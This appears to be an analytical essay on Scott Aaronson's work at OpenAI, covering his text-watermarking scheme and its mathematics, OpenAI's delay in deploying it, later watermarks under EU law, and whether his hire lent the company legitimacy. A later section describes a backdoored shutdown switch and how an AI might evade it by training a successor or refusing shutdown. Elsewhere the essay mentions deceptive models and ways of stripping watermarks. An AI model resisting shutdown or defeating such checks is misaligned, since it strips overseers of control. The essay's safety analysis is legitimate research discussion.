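# Scott Aaronson at OpenAI: did an academic's move help AI safety or lend the company legitimacy?

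## The June 2022 announcement and how readers responded

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He works on quantum computing and on computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. Since 2005 he has written a blog, Shtetl-Optimized. In June 2022 he announced there that he was taking a year's leave to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that had built the language model GPT-3. He ended up staying two years. People still disagree about whether the move did much for safety or mostly gave a respected name to a company competing to build more powerful AI.

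A few terms recur in that dispute. AI safety is the broad effort to prevent harm from AI, from misuse of today's systems to loss of control over future ones. AI alignment is narrower and means getting an AI system to do what people intend and nothing they don't. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. A frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models, does all of this work, so a person who joins for the safety work may also contribute to acceleration, the faster development of more powerful AI. A well-regarded recruit can also lend the company legitimacy, meaning that his reputation makes it look more responsible regardless of what it does.

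In mid-2022, OpenAI was not yet widely known, and ChatGPT was five months away. Its two best-known products were GPT-3 and DALL-E 2. GPT-3 was a neural network with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next word across a large part of the internet's public text. DALL-E 2 turned written descriptions into pictures. In his announcement, *OpenAI!*, Aaronson quoted the company's founding mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. He immediately added that OpenAI was also a for-profit enterprise with investors, paying customers and serious competitors.

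### From a blog comment to a job

The move began with a hypothetical question. In February 2022 Aaronson wrote a post, *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, praising a DeepMind program that solved programming-contest problems. A reader called Max Ra asked in the comments what would persuade him to work on alignment, even for a week. Aaronson replied that he would need a technical question, possibly a small one, that someone could answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on things because he felt he should.

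Another reader, Matt Putz, asked whether any sum of money would persuade him. Aaronson said that for him it was not about money, but that $500,000 might be enough to justify a year's leave to his family, if some team had interesting problems he could help with. But he added that the team could probably spend the money better on other people, perhaps his own students.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether Aaronson was serious. Aaronson later told Daniel Filan (2023), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he had been very sceptical at first and had wondered why OpenAI wanted him. He was a quantum theorist who had studied AI for only a year or two in graduate school, around 2000. Talking with Leike, others at OpenAI and people elsewhere in AI safety changed his mind.

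Aaronson planned to spend one year at OpenAI, working mostly from home in Texas for family reasons and travelling now and then to the San Francisco office. He kept 30% of his time for UT Austin's Quantum Information Center and for his students and postdocs. His colleagues at OpenAI would include Leike, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement covering the company's proprietary information. At the end of the year he planned to return to full-time teaching and quantum research. About ten days after the announcement, Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that it was "for now, only a year". By January 2024, when The Texas Orator (2024) interviewed him, he was describing a leave of "a couple of years".

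In February, Aaronson had asked for a research question first, but by June he had the job and was still looking for one. After a week of meetings in the Bay Area, he wrote that he did not yet know what he would work on and listed three possibilities. The list did not include watermarking, the marking of machine-written text, which he later developed at OpenAI.

### Three candidate projects

One was a theory of learning in dangerous environments, where, as he put it, "making the wrong query might kill you". Ordinary learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs before it can predict well (its "sample complexity") and assumes that mistakes provide information and do little harm. That assumption fails for a system whose errors nobody can undo. If every query carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, a learner that makes 100 queries has only about a 37% chance of surviving. The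 learner has to be able to infer from the structure of the problem which queries are dangerous.

Aaronson called the scenario "Minesweeper Learning", after the computer game in which each safe square shows how many mines touch it. He hoped for a general account of which games of this kind a player can win safely, given the information available, and then for strategies that win with the fewest queries. A commenter named Vanessa, who had worked on the same problem, pointed out that efficient methods can come close to the best possible long-run behaviour if every mistake is recoverable. She added that even coming close is NP-hard when some mistakes are permanent, so probably no efficient method exists for the general case. She proposed starting from behaviour already known to be safe and exploring outward from it, although the resulting agent would never take a long-term risk. Aaronson called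 this the closest thing he had seen to his idea, though he had assumed an adversary who picks the worst case and she had assumed known odds over the possibilities.

Another candidate project was to work out what would count as an "explanation" of a deep neural network's output, and how hard it is to compute one. A commenter called gg showed that the difficulty arises even with a moderately complicated polynomial in two variables. If someone asks what makes its value large, a suitable change of coordinates makes the correct answer "the new variable v makes it large", which is uninformative. More people were already working on this project than on the others. Another reader, Kristijonas, noted that explainability already had more than 20 years of research behind it, including recent papers on exactly the complexity questions Aaronson had raised.

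Aaronson's remaining idea, the closest to his expertise, was to study how weaker agents can verify the behaviour of stronger ones. A completed sudoku, for example, is much quicker to check than to solve. Complexity theorists suspect that for a large family of problems this gap grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size, which is roughly what the unproved statement P ≠ NP asserts. People might then be able to check work they could never do themselves. The gap is much smaller in machine learning. Recognising a picture of a cat is easier than drawing one, but not astronomically easier, and engineers can even use the drawing system to improve the recognising system. Aaronson wanted to model this gap mathematically and find out how far one could widen it, for instance by having two competing AIs debate in front of a weaker judge.

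One such result in complexity theory, the theorem IP = PSPACE, implies that a checker with modest computing power can verify claims far beyond its own ability to work out by asking a powerful, untrustworthy opponent randomly chosen questions. Aaronson found AI safety researchers more enthusiastic about such theorems than he was. He thought the theorems might help "on some level" and needed more work. They concern exactly stated mathematical claims, and "this system is aligned" is not yet such a claim. He told a commenter who asked for the complexity of alignment that most of the work lay in defining what it means to align one agent with another.

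Much of this enthusiasm came from Paul Christiano, whom Aaronson had taught as an undergraduate at MIT and who had brought ideas from complexity theory into AI safety. Christiano had helped start OpenAI's safety group, then left to found the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Aaronson joked that he was following in his student's footsteps.

Some readers doubted that this kind of theory would apply to real systems. One, signing as Set theorist, observed that complexity theory had done little for the study of human minds and asked why artificial ones should be different. In reply, Aaronson made the good point that scientists have to take the brain as they find it and can probe it only crudely, whereas they can build an AI program and examine it however they can. He did not answer mtraven, who argued from computer security that attackers beat sound encryption by exploiting physical side effects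 that the mathematics leaves out, such as changes in power consumption. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related point in a debate that Aaronson hosted later that month. Pinker expected each danger from AI to need its own mixture of policies and patches, as fires and drownings do, and wondered whether abstract foundations would help with any of them.

### Why he had stayed away

Aaronson had known the people who worry about AI destroying humanity since about 2005, and had read their best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for nearly as long. He never dismissed the worry, but he could see nothing useful to do about it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, he argued that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because researchers need an external check to find out when they have gone wrong. Quantum computing had the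 theory long before it had the machines, while deep learning had data and almost no theory. He thought alignment had neither experiments nor such a theory, and that a field without them risks working on whatever its influential figures call important.

GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 changed Aaronson's view. Researchers could now test safeguards on real systems, and the misuse of AI for propaganda, spam or students' homework had become a practical concern. Christiano and others had also begun to develop a theory of AI safety. But that same June, Yudkowsky published a long argument that humanity was almost certainly doomed and that no line of safety research looked promising. Aaronson remarked on the irony that he and Yudkowsky had swapped places.

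Aaronson's case depends on dangerous abilities emerging gradually, since otherwise experiments on GPT-3 would teach us nothing about a far more capable AI. Filan objected that the frightening systems will be the ones clever enough to deceive their makers. Aaronson granted that a sudden jump to a perfectly deceptive AI would leave no hope, but he found a gradual path more plausible. He expected many AIs that lie badly to appear before one that hides its plans from everyone. He cited a GPT model that someone had asked to write a sorting program with a concealed quirk in how it treated the number five. The model put the quirk in a condition named "not five". His argument is a reason to start work on weak systems, though a single example of clumsy deception is limited evidence about how later systems will behave.

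### The comment thread

The announcement drew 222 responses. Ten are automatic notices of links from other pages, and about forty are Aaronson's own replies. Most of the rest are congratulations, technical suggestions, or talk about superintelligence and science fiction, with a handful of insults about his age and usefulness. Very few touch on whether he should be lending OpenAI his name or whether his work might speed up AI. The thread is a friendly sample, and the two criticisms Aaronson answered in a June 18 update came from elsewhere on social media. One was that OpenAI might be hiring him for his name.

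In comment 43, PublicSchoolGrad made the most direct challenge to the enterprise, asking what Aaronson thought of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers formerly at Google. The commenter wrote that some critics regard the focus on "safety" instead of "ethics" as whitewashing the dangers of powerful technology in the hands of an elite. Aaronson declined to judge the two researchers' work before reading it and asked for papers with consequences for technical projects he could take on at OpenAI. PublicSchoolGrad sent one, and the exchange ended. Aaronson's request was reasonable for someone choosing a research topic, but it didn't address the complaint about who controls the technology.

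In comment 44, a commenter called "I" asked why Aaronson had joined OpenAI rather than Christiano's organisation, given how well the two men worked together. Aaronson replied that he would keep talking to researchers elsewhere, which does not explain his choice. The two employers have since become less distinct, because Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, in September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving in 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

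In comments 66 and 83, clayton called the apparent lack of trained philosophers and ethicists at "for-profit safety companies" a red flag, but welcomed Aaronson's arrival. Aaronson first joked that ethics might be too important to leave to ethicists. When pressed, he said he would gladly support a programme covering every danger from biased algorithms to AI overtaking humanity, but had little patience with people who cared only about biased algorithms and ridiculed anyone worried about AI overtaking humanity.

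The best argument in the thread was about timing. In his update, Aaronson admitted that he had waited until the subject was respectable. He defended the wait by saying he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so the time to join a fringe topic is when one can foresee its path into the mainstream. He allowed that this might be self-serving. In comment 106, niplav objected that this is a bad general rule, since a fringe topic reaches the mainstream only if some people take it up early and put up with the ridicule. Aaronson conceded the point in comment 111. He wrote that every field needs its prophet, naming David Deutsch for quantum computing and Yudkowsky for AI safety, and that it also needs the "gentrifiers" who arrive once clear technical progress is possible. He said he could only ever be a gentrifier,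 because he could not bear to have no scientific answer to people who sneered. This holds up as a defence of his own choice of work. It also means that he brought respectability with him, which at least one reader, Edan Maor, hoped he would do.

Acceleration came up mainly in comments by fred, who posted often. In comment 88, fred described an arms race in which some people try to act as the AI's jailers while others make it as powerful as they can, and a country that slows down cannot count on China or Russia to do the same. In comment 172, fred argued that safety tests on weak systems may reveal little about strong ones, so safety researchers need state-of-the-art AI to test, much as if engineers had to check nuclear safety procedures on reactors close to meltdown. If fred is right, safety researchers have a reason to work inside a frontier lab, but there is equally reason to fear that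 safety work will become an excuse for building the next model. Aaronson replied to several of fred's other comments, but to neither of these.

The sharper question appeared on LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. In a thread titled *scott aaronson is joining openai to work on ai safety*, a commenter asked how confident anyone could be that doing this work "at literal OpenAI" was good on net. The commenter most wanted to hear from Christiano, who had worked there and left.

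## What he worked on and what OpenAI did with it

The best argument for working inside a frontier lab is that a researcher there can turn an idea into a safeguard on a product people use. Aaronson had one idea that got far enough to test this argument, a watermark for text. The watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a model's writing that lets anyone with a secret key check later whether the model wrote it.

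Aaronson told Filan that he had spent the summer of 2022 looking for something a theoretical computer scientist could contribute. Trolls were impersonating people in his blog's comments, and he realised how much easier GPT would make that. Mass-produced propaganda, personalised spam and ghost-written term papers all depend on hiding the machine's part in the writing. He began raising the problem inside OpenAI about three months before ChatGPT made it familiar to teachers.

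OpenAI had simpler options. It could store everything its models wrote and look up any suspicious text. But people edit what they copy, so the search would have to match fragments, and a clever user might use the answers to learn what other people had been writing. OpenAI could also train a classifier to tell human from machine prose. It released one in early 2023, but such tools made embarrassing mistakes, such as attributing parts of the Bible to a bot. Aaronson expected classifiers to get worse as models got better at writing like people. That prediction has held up poorly. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, a blog post from August 2026, he wrote that he now sends colleagues who want to catch cheating students to Pangram, a detector that uses no watermark.

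### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every candidate token a probability, and the company's server then draws one at random. Aaronson's scheme changes only how the server makes that draw. He sketched it in his November 2022 lecture and gave Filan the exact rule a few months later.

The server feeds each candidate token, together with the few tokens before it, into a function that depends on a secret key and returns a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random unless you have the key, which lets you recompute them. The server then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. A small p makes the exponent large, which pushes r^(1/p) toward 0, so an unlikely token is picked only when its r is very close to 1. Suppose one token has probability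 0.9 and another 0.1. If the unlikely token's r is 0.9, its result is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the server picks the likely token as long as that token's r is above about 0.39.

This doesn't distort the model's choices. To someone without the key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that a token's score, r^(1/p), is below some value x is x^p, and its probability density at x is p·x^(p−1). The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance that all their scores are below x is x^(1−p). The token is chosen if its score is x and all the others are lower. Multiplying its density by x^(1−p) gives p, whatever x is. Summing over all x from 0 to 1 gives p again, so each token is chosen exactly as often as it would be in an ordinary random draw.

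So a watermark need not make the writing worse, although people often assume it must. John Gruber, who blogs about Apple, made this complaint about Anthropic's watermark in 2026. Aaronson replied, rudely but correctly, that the "original" text was itself only one random draw from many possible texts.

The guarantee holds only on average over all possible keys. A fixed key always gives the same r to the same short run of tokens, so a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer twice. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness, which weakens the signal. He credits the researchers Christ, Gunn and Zamir with a later scheme whose output is cryptographically indistinguishable from unmarked text.

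The detector needs the key to check a text, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recomputes r for every token and adds up ln(1/(1−r)), which grows quickly as r approaches 1. In text that the scheme did not produce, r is a random number, so each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high r, so the total is larger.

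If the model always has four equally likely tokens to choose from, the server picks the one with the largest of four random numbers, and that token's expected score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. A hundred such tokens score about 208. A hundred tokens of ordinary text score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so the marked passage scores almost eleven standard deviations higher. A detector that flags scores above 150 would wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary passage in 10,000 and would still catch nearly every marked one.

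But a token that the model is certain of, such as the "4" after "2+2=", carries no signal. The model picks it whatever its r is, so it scores 1 on average, just as ordinary text does. A list of the first 200 prime numbers has almost no room for a watermark, and most prose falls between the primes and the four-way choice. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows as log(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable chance of error and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. Halving the entropy quadruples the length of text required, while going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it.

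Aaronson made each run five tokens long. Changing one word spoils only the few runs that contain it, so the mark survives light editing. Heavier rewriting weakens it, and translation or paraphrase by another model can remove it altogether.

By November 2022 an OpenAI engineer, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had built a working prototype, and a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. The clearest benefit Aaronson got from working at OpenAI was that, within months, a colleague was testing his theorem on the company's own models.

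### Why OpenAI held it back

Aaronson told his lecture audience that he hoped to see the watermark in future GPT releases, but OpenAI never switched it on while he was there. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had debated the project for about two years and that the tool had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one of those people said, in an extract quoted in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. According to a newsletter summary of the report, *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector*, the method was 99.9% effective given enough new text. That figure is less informative than it sounds because it does not separate missed watermarks from false accusations.

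The Journal also described two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. People worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% thought it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, since a determined cheat could switch to an unmarked model.

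OpenAI gave different reasons in public. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), dated August 4, it called its method "highly accurate" and resistant to local edits, but trivial for bad actors to get around. They could, for example, have the model insert a special character between all the words and then delete it. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use ChatGPT to help them write in a language that isn't their own, and pointed out that even a low error rate produces many false alarms when the detector checks enough text. A detector that wrongly flags one honest essay in 10,000 would flag 1,000 out of ten million.

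These drawbacks are real, but the one about stigma is easy to misread. Classifiers can mistake a non-native English speaker's own prose for a machine's, but a watermark detector would correctly find that the writer had used ChatGPT. The harm would come from readers who treat any such use as cheating. OpenAI's update did not mention losing customers, but Aaronson, who was there for most of the debate, wrote in 2026 that this had been the leadership's main worry.

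In the summer of 2023, OpenAI, Google and other companies made a voluntary commitment to the White House to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. This was a promise to develop such a system, but not quite a promise to use one. By the Journal's timeline, OpenAI had a text watermark ready at about that time.

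### Google's watermark and the European law

Google DeepMind did deploy a text watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models. The server draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, using a secret key to determine the winners. When one token has nearly all the probability, the candidates are usually identical and the tournament changes nothing, so SynthID-Text, like Aaronson's scheme, is weak on factual answers. The detector can run without the language model and classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain.

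Google DeepMind tested the system on live Gemini traffic by comparing users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. tianpan.co's *Statistical Watermarking for LLM Output* (2026) reports no measurable loss of quality across 20 million users, though Google DeepMind itself counted responses, not users. The test shows that a watermark doesn't have to make a popular chatbot worse. It didn't measure whether users would have left had they known about the watermark, which was the question in OpenAI's survey.

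Aaronson regards SynthID as a descendant of his proposal. He never published a paper on his scheme, and by early 2023 he was telling Filan that others had independently rediscovered some of the same ideas. But he gave many talks about it, including one at Anthropic. Anthropic credited him when it announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text with a version of SynthID.

By then, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act required companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, with enforcement beginning on August 2, 2026, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). The rule covers text, "with the exception of very short text", according to Information Age. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that companies had until December 2 to bring older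 models into line. California also passed a marking law, but Aaronson notes with regret that it applies only to audiovisual content.

On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain, which it presented as a response to the European law in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Rijo (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU were to get the watermark by default over the following weeks. Business customers using OpenAI's API can turn it on anywhere in the world. Nothing changes for other users. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, so a university teacher outside that group still can't check an essay for the watermark.

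Like Aaronson's scheme, textGrain uses a secret key and the preceding words to steer the choice of the next one. Its designers limited how much of the model's randomness the mark may use, which deals with the problem of repeated answers. Its lead author is Li Xiang of the University of Pennsylvania, and its corresponding author is Su Weijie of OpenAI, according to Fan Xiaoli (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Replacing a tenth of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%.

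In 2026 OpenAI launched a watermark with much the same weaknesses it had cited in 2024 as reasons for holding one back. The difference was the law, which also binds OpenAI's rivals in Europe and so removes most of the commercial risk there. OpenAI still leaves the mark off by default where the law does not apply. This fits Aaronson's account of the earlier decision better than it fits OpenAI's. It also counts against the strong form of the "inside help" argument. Aaronson had a working result, a prototype and weekly calls with the company's chief scientist, but these were not enough to get the safeguard into the product.

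His idea spread further outside OpenAI. On December 2, 2026, the French company Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which describes a watermark built on Aaronson's selection rule, usually called Gumbel-max sampling. The watermark rotates among several hidden keys to keep answers varied, and its detector identifies 91–95% of marked texts with one false alarm in a thousand. One of Aaronson's blog readers, at Claremont Graduate University, wrote that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, now offers a Gumbel watermark as a setting. Aaronson could have spread the idea just as well from a university. Others were finding it too, so something similar would probably have appeared without him.

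### The other projects

Aaronson's other main idea at OpenAI was a cryptographic off-switch. A very capable AI might foresee the use of an ordinary off-switch and disable it. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had shown how to plant a backdoor in a simple neural network, so that a secret input triggers behaviour the planter has chosen. Even someone who can read every number in the network can't find the backdoor without solving the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of points that are all connected to one another, hidden among otherwise random connections. Computer scientists believe this is very hard. The proof covers only neural networks with two layers.

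Some people took the result as bad news because it means a malicious developer could hide something undetectable in a model. Aaronson proposed that an AI's makers plant the backdoor themselves, as a shutdown command the AI could not find in its own weights. He saw that the AI could get around this by training a successor without the backdoor, though it would then have its own alignment problem of making the successor share its goals. More simply, it could add a rule never to carry out a shutdown. To work despite such a rule, the hidden command would have to trigger something the AI might also do in its normal work. Filan suggested using the watermark as the trigger, so that the AI would shut down when it read text with a high enough watermark score. Aaronson liked this idea but did not know how to hide the scoring inside the network.

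He told Filan that this work was less developed than the watermark. "Minesweeper Learning", from his original list, had led to good questions, such as how likely a perfect player is to win on a board of a given size, but he announced no theorem from it. The interactive proofs that OpenAI had used to recruit him remained only an analogy.

### Misuse and loss of control

A watermark protects against people who misuse AI. Many of the people most worried about AI instead fear a system that slips out of human control, and a watermark doesn't help with that. Sutskever seems to have had a similar reservation. In their weekly calls, he would encourage Aaronson to continue his concrete projects and then ask for "the mathematical definition of goodness". Filan raised the objection directly, asking how stopping students from cheating relates to matters of cosmic concern.

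Aaronson answered that the two problems lie on one path. If nobody can stop GPT from giving bomb-making advice, he said, there is little hope of aligning a superhuman AI. He compared this to P versus NP, where researchers have solved a series of problems that lie on any path to the answer, without knowing how far they still have to go. He added that if no path leads from today's models to a truly dangerous AI, there may be less to worry about.

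The last step doesn't work, even on his own terms. He had conceded to Filan that a sudden jump to a deceptive superintelligence would leave humanity without hope. A missing path would make today's research useless without making the danger smaller. The point about bomb-making advice is better, but it supports a different kind of research. Getting a model to refuse such requests means changing what the model does, whereas the watermark is a wrapper around an unchanged model. Aaronson liked this because he could prove things about the wrapper without understanding the network inside. The watermark also works only while the company controls the server, and his critics worry about the case where the company has lost that control.

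Aaronson set out a stronger defence in a November 2022 post, *Reform AI Alignment*. He wrote that he worried at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon as about AI with goals of its own, and that he expected the human threat to become existential much sooner. If he is right, preventing misuse is an important part of AI safety. But a watermark helps only against misuse that depends on passing off a machine's text as a person's. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer network or design a pathogen has no reason to care whether the instructions carry a hidden mark. The off-switch was aimed much more directly at loss of control, but it was still a sketch when he described it to Filan.

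## Whether his name lent OpenAI legitimacy or helped speed up AI

When a respected scientist joins OpenAI to work on safety, other scientists may take AI safety more seriously, and the public may trust OpenAI more. Someone may welcome the first effect but regret the second.

### The standing of AI safety

Some LessWrong commenters in June 2022 expected Aaronson's name to do more good than his research. They argued that people judge an idea partly by who already accepts it, so having a scientist of his standing work on AI safety would help researchers, funders and policymakers see it as a legitimate problem. Each respected recruit would also make the next one easier to recruit, and professors tend to bring their graduate students along.

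One commenter doubted that famous recruits from outside machine learning would persuade the field's leading figures, who mattered most, and thought the attempt could backfire. The commenter also wanted only ambassadors who understood the risk very clearly. Both objections could apply to Aaronson, a newcomer from quantum computing.

Aaronson's own history gives the snowball theory only modest support. Christiano had moved into AI safety years earlier, but GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 did more than Christiano's work to win Aaronson over. By March 2023 the subject had become so respectable that, as Aaronson noted, Henry Kissinger was discussing it in The Wall Street Journal. The release of ChatGPT explains that change far better than any one recruit does. Aaronson probably brought in some students and colleagues, and in 2024 he said he planned to recruit more, but the field was already growing quickly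 when he joined.

### The standing of OpenAI

One commenter in the same LessWrong thread thought the worst realistic outcome was that Aaronson would give OpenAI unwarranted confidence in how well aligned its own models were. The more common worry is about outsiders' confidence, and Aaronson raised it himself in his June 18 update. He asked whether people should worry that OpenAI wanted to be able to say it had Scott Aaronson on the problem, and didn't care what its safety researchers came up with. He said he couldn't prove that they shouldn't, and that people would have to judge him by his work. He added that OpenAI's staff had discussed the questions with him in detail and with open minds, and that he wouldn't have joined otherwise.

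This was candid, but we can't answer that question by judging the quality of his work. A watermark with a proof shows that Aaronson is a good theorist. The worry was about what OpenAI would do with his results, and a company that wanted only his name could have let him do excellent research and then ignored it.

Aaronson's name reassured some people before he had even chosen a project. In a comment on the announcement, a reader signing as "afraid" wrote that the news made them slightly more likely to live into their thirties. Chris Lawnsby, a mathematics teacher frightened by Yudkowsky's posts, felt much better knowing that someone with "genuine credibility" was working on the problem. Neither mentioned trusting OpenAI, and readers of Aaronson's blog are hardly typical of the public.

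Aaronson also vouched for the company directly. In a March 2023 post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he fully endorsed a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on how the company would approach artificial general intelligence, and hoped that society would hold OpenAI to it. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that in two years he had never found a smoke-filled room where people laughed at anyone who took safety seriously.

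The commenter Seth Finkelstein thought this proved nothing. He wrote that nobody with any sense explains a scheme to its "Useful Idiots". He compared Aaronson's position to that of the scientists who had been Jeffrey Epstein's guests, since Epstein would not have told them that their role was to make him respectable. He believed the people with the money were using talk of AI doom as a smokescreen, however sincerely others believed it.

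Aaronson replied that he had chosen to use theoretical computer science to understand AI safety, and that near-term misuse, long-term existential risk or plain curiosity could each justify the choice. He added that if Finkelstein wanted him in a different fight, he should say which one. This defends the research topic well, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI gained from his presence whatever his motives were. Finkelstein said he wasn't asking Aaronson to join any fight. He objected that the passage about the smoke-filled room read like "a kind of institutional character endorsement", as if an organisation full of good people must do good things. Aaronson said he had stated a fact and drawn no inference from it. He also thought OpenAI's critics were most persuasive when they granted that most employees meant well and argued that this might not be enough.

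By that point the two men didn't disagree about much. But Finkelstein was right that readers of such a passage will draw the inference whether or not the writer does.

Another commenter, hnau, had a less sinister theory. Technology companies often keep a project going to placate valued, long-serving technical staff, and engineers disparagingly call this a "science project". hnau suggested that Aaronson himself might be OpenAI's science project if he couldn't identify another one there. On this theory, his name mattered mostly inside the company.

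The idea that Aaronson's project existed to placate people at OpenAI fits the facts only in part. OpenAI did not release his watermark. But Aaronson was a temporary contractor, so the people being placated would have to be Leike and Sutskever, who had recruited him. OpenAI also surveyed its users about watermarking and argued over its release for about two years, which is a lot of effort for a project meant only to keep a colleague happy. The watermark looks more like a serious proposal that OpenAI held back out of commercial caution.

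### What a hire tells an outsider

Suppose you think a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about safety. Suppose also, using made-up numbers, that a sincere company would hire a famous safety researcher with probability 0.6, and an insincere one would do so for the publicity with probability 0.5. Learning of the hire would then raise the probability that the company is sincere only from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

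Now suppose the company does something for safety that loses it customers or delays a product. A sincere company would do this with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.1, so your estimate that the company is sincere rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. If the company had the chance to do this and didn't, your estimate falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. OpenAI had such a chance with the watermark, which it left switched off, but it had some respectable reasons for holding back, so the real drop should be smaller.

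The same arithmetic gives "lending legitimacy" a fairly exact meaning. Suppose an observer puts the probability that an insincere company would hire such a person at 0.1, when it is really 0.5. The observer will be about 86% confident that the company is sincere, when the evidence supports only 55%. The extra 31 points are unearned trust. They come from underestimating how likely an insincere company is to make the hire, which the observer can do even if Aaronson says nothing false.

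His reports from inside OpenAI deserve more weight than the fact that he worked there, at least where they concern people he met. They are weak evidence about the leadership's private motives because, as another commenter, John Schilling, pointed out, nobody would have spoken candidly in front of him.

Research on industry ties only indirectly addresses how much unearned trust a famous hire creates. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) defines any academic who also has a company affiliation as having a conflict of interest, whether or not the affiliation changes what the person does. Aaronson, who kept his university post, would have one under this definition. The paper cites an earlier finding that such double affiliations are uncommon, held by under 5% of authors with more than one affiliation across the disciplines studied. Looser ties are common in computer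 science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites work by Abdalla and Abdalla finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some time taken money from, or worked for, a big technology company. It also criticises a policy article for not disclosing the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Aaronson, by contrast, announced his OpenAI affiliation on his blog before he started.

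A third paper, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), discusses how the companies that regulators might want to restrain also hold the data scientists need to study them and fund much of the research. This makes it reasonable to worry about what industry-linked scientists publish. But none of these three papers measures whether hiring a scientist makes people trust the company more. An experiment could measure this by giving randomly chosen readers the same description of an AI company, with and without a famous safety recruit, and asking how much they trust it.

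A recruit can limit the damage by saying exactly how far his endorsement goes. Joe Carlsmith tried this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), when he left a philanthropic funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He acknowledged that safety researchers who join AI companies may signal more approval than they feel, and so lead people to trust the companies too much. He wrote that the kind of technology Anthropic builds has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He did admit to some endorsement, since he felt more comfortable at Anthropic than he would have at some of its competitors.

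One reader thought Carlsmith's essay made a complete case for refusing the job. Another asked, in the LessWrong discussion of the essay, why someone who might help judge whether a model was safe to release would accept shares in the company. Carlsmith said he would take them for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security, but would keep the question open. An Anthropic employee had considered giving up all of their shares, mainly so that outsiders could see that one person at the company was free of that financial bias. Aaronson, as a contractor, had no shares.

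When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he published a shorter disclaimer, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He wrote that his arrival was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is good advice, and it agrees with the calculation above. Aaronson had less to disclaim because he largely trusted the people he worked with. He reported that opinion honestly, but some readers may have taken it as evidence about the company.

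### Whether he helped speed up AI

Safety work can also speed up AI directly, if it produces a technique that makes models more capable or easier to sell. The reply on LessWrong was that alignment theory is among the work least likely to do this. That holds up well in Aaronson's case. His watermark left the model itself unchanged, and a hidden off-switch would not make a model more capable, so his work probably did almost nothing to speed up AI directly.

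The commenter who gave that reply also cited Christiano's 2021 answer to someone who asked whether alignment researchers should still look for jobs at OpenAI. Christiano was tentatively enthusiastic. He thought that even if alignment turned out not to be very hard, humanity might fail at it by doing a poor job at the critical moment, and that teams with practice in aligning the best current models would do a better job. If alignment did need big new ideas, he thought the same teams would test and adopt them.

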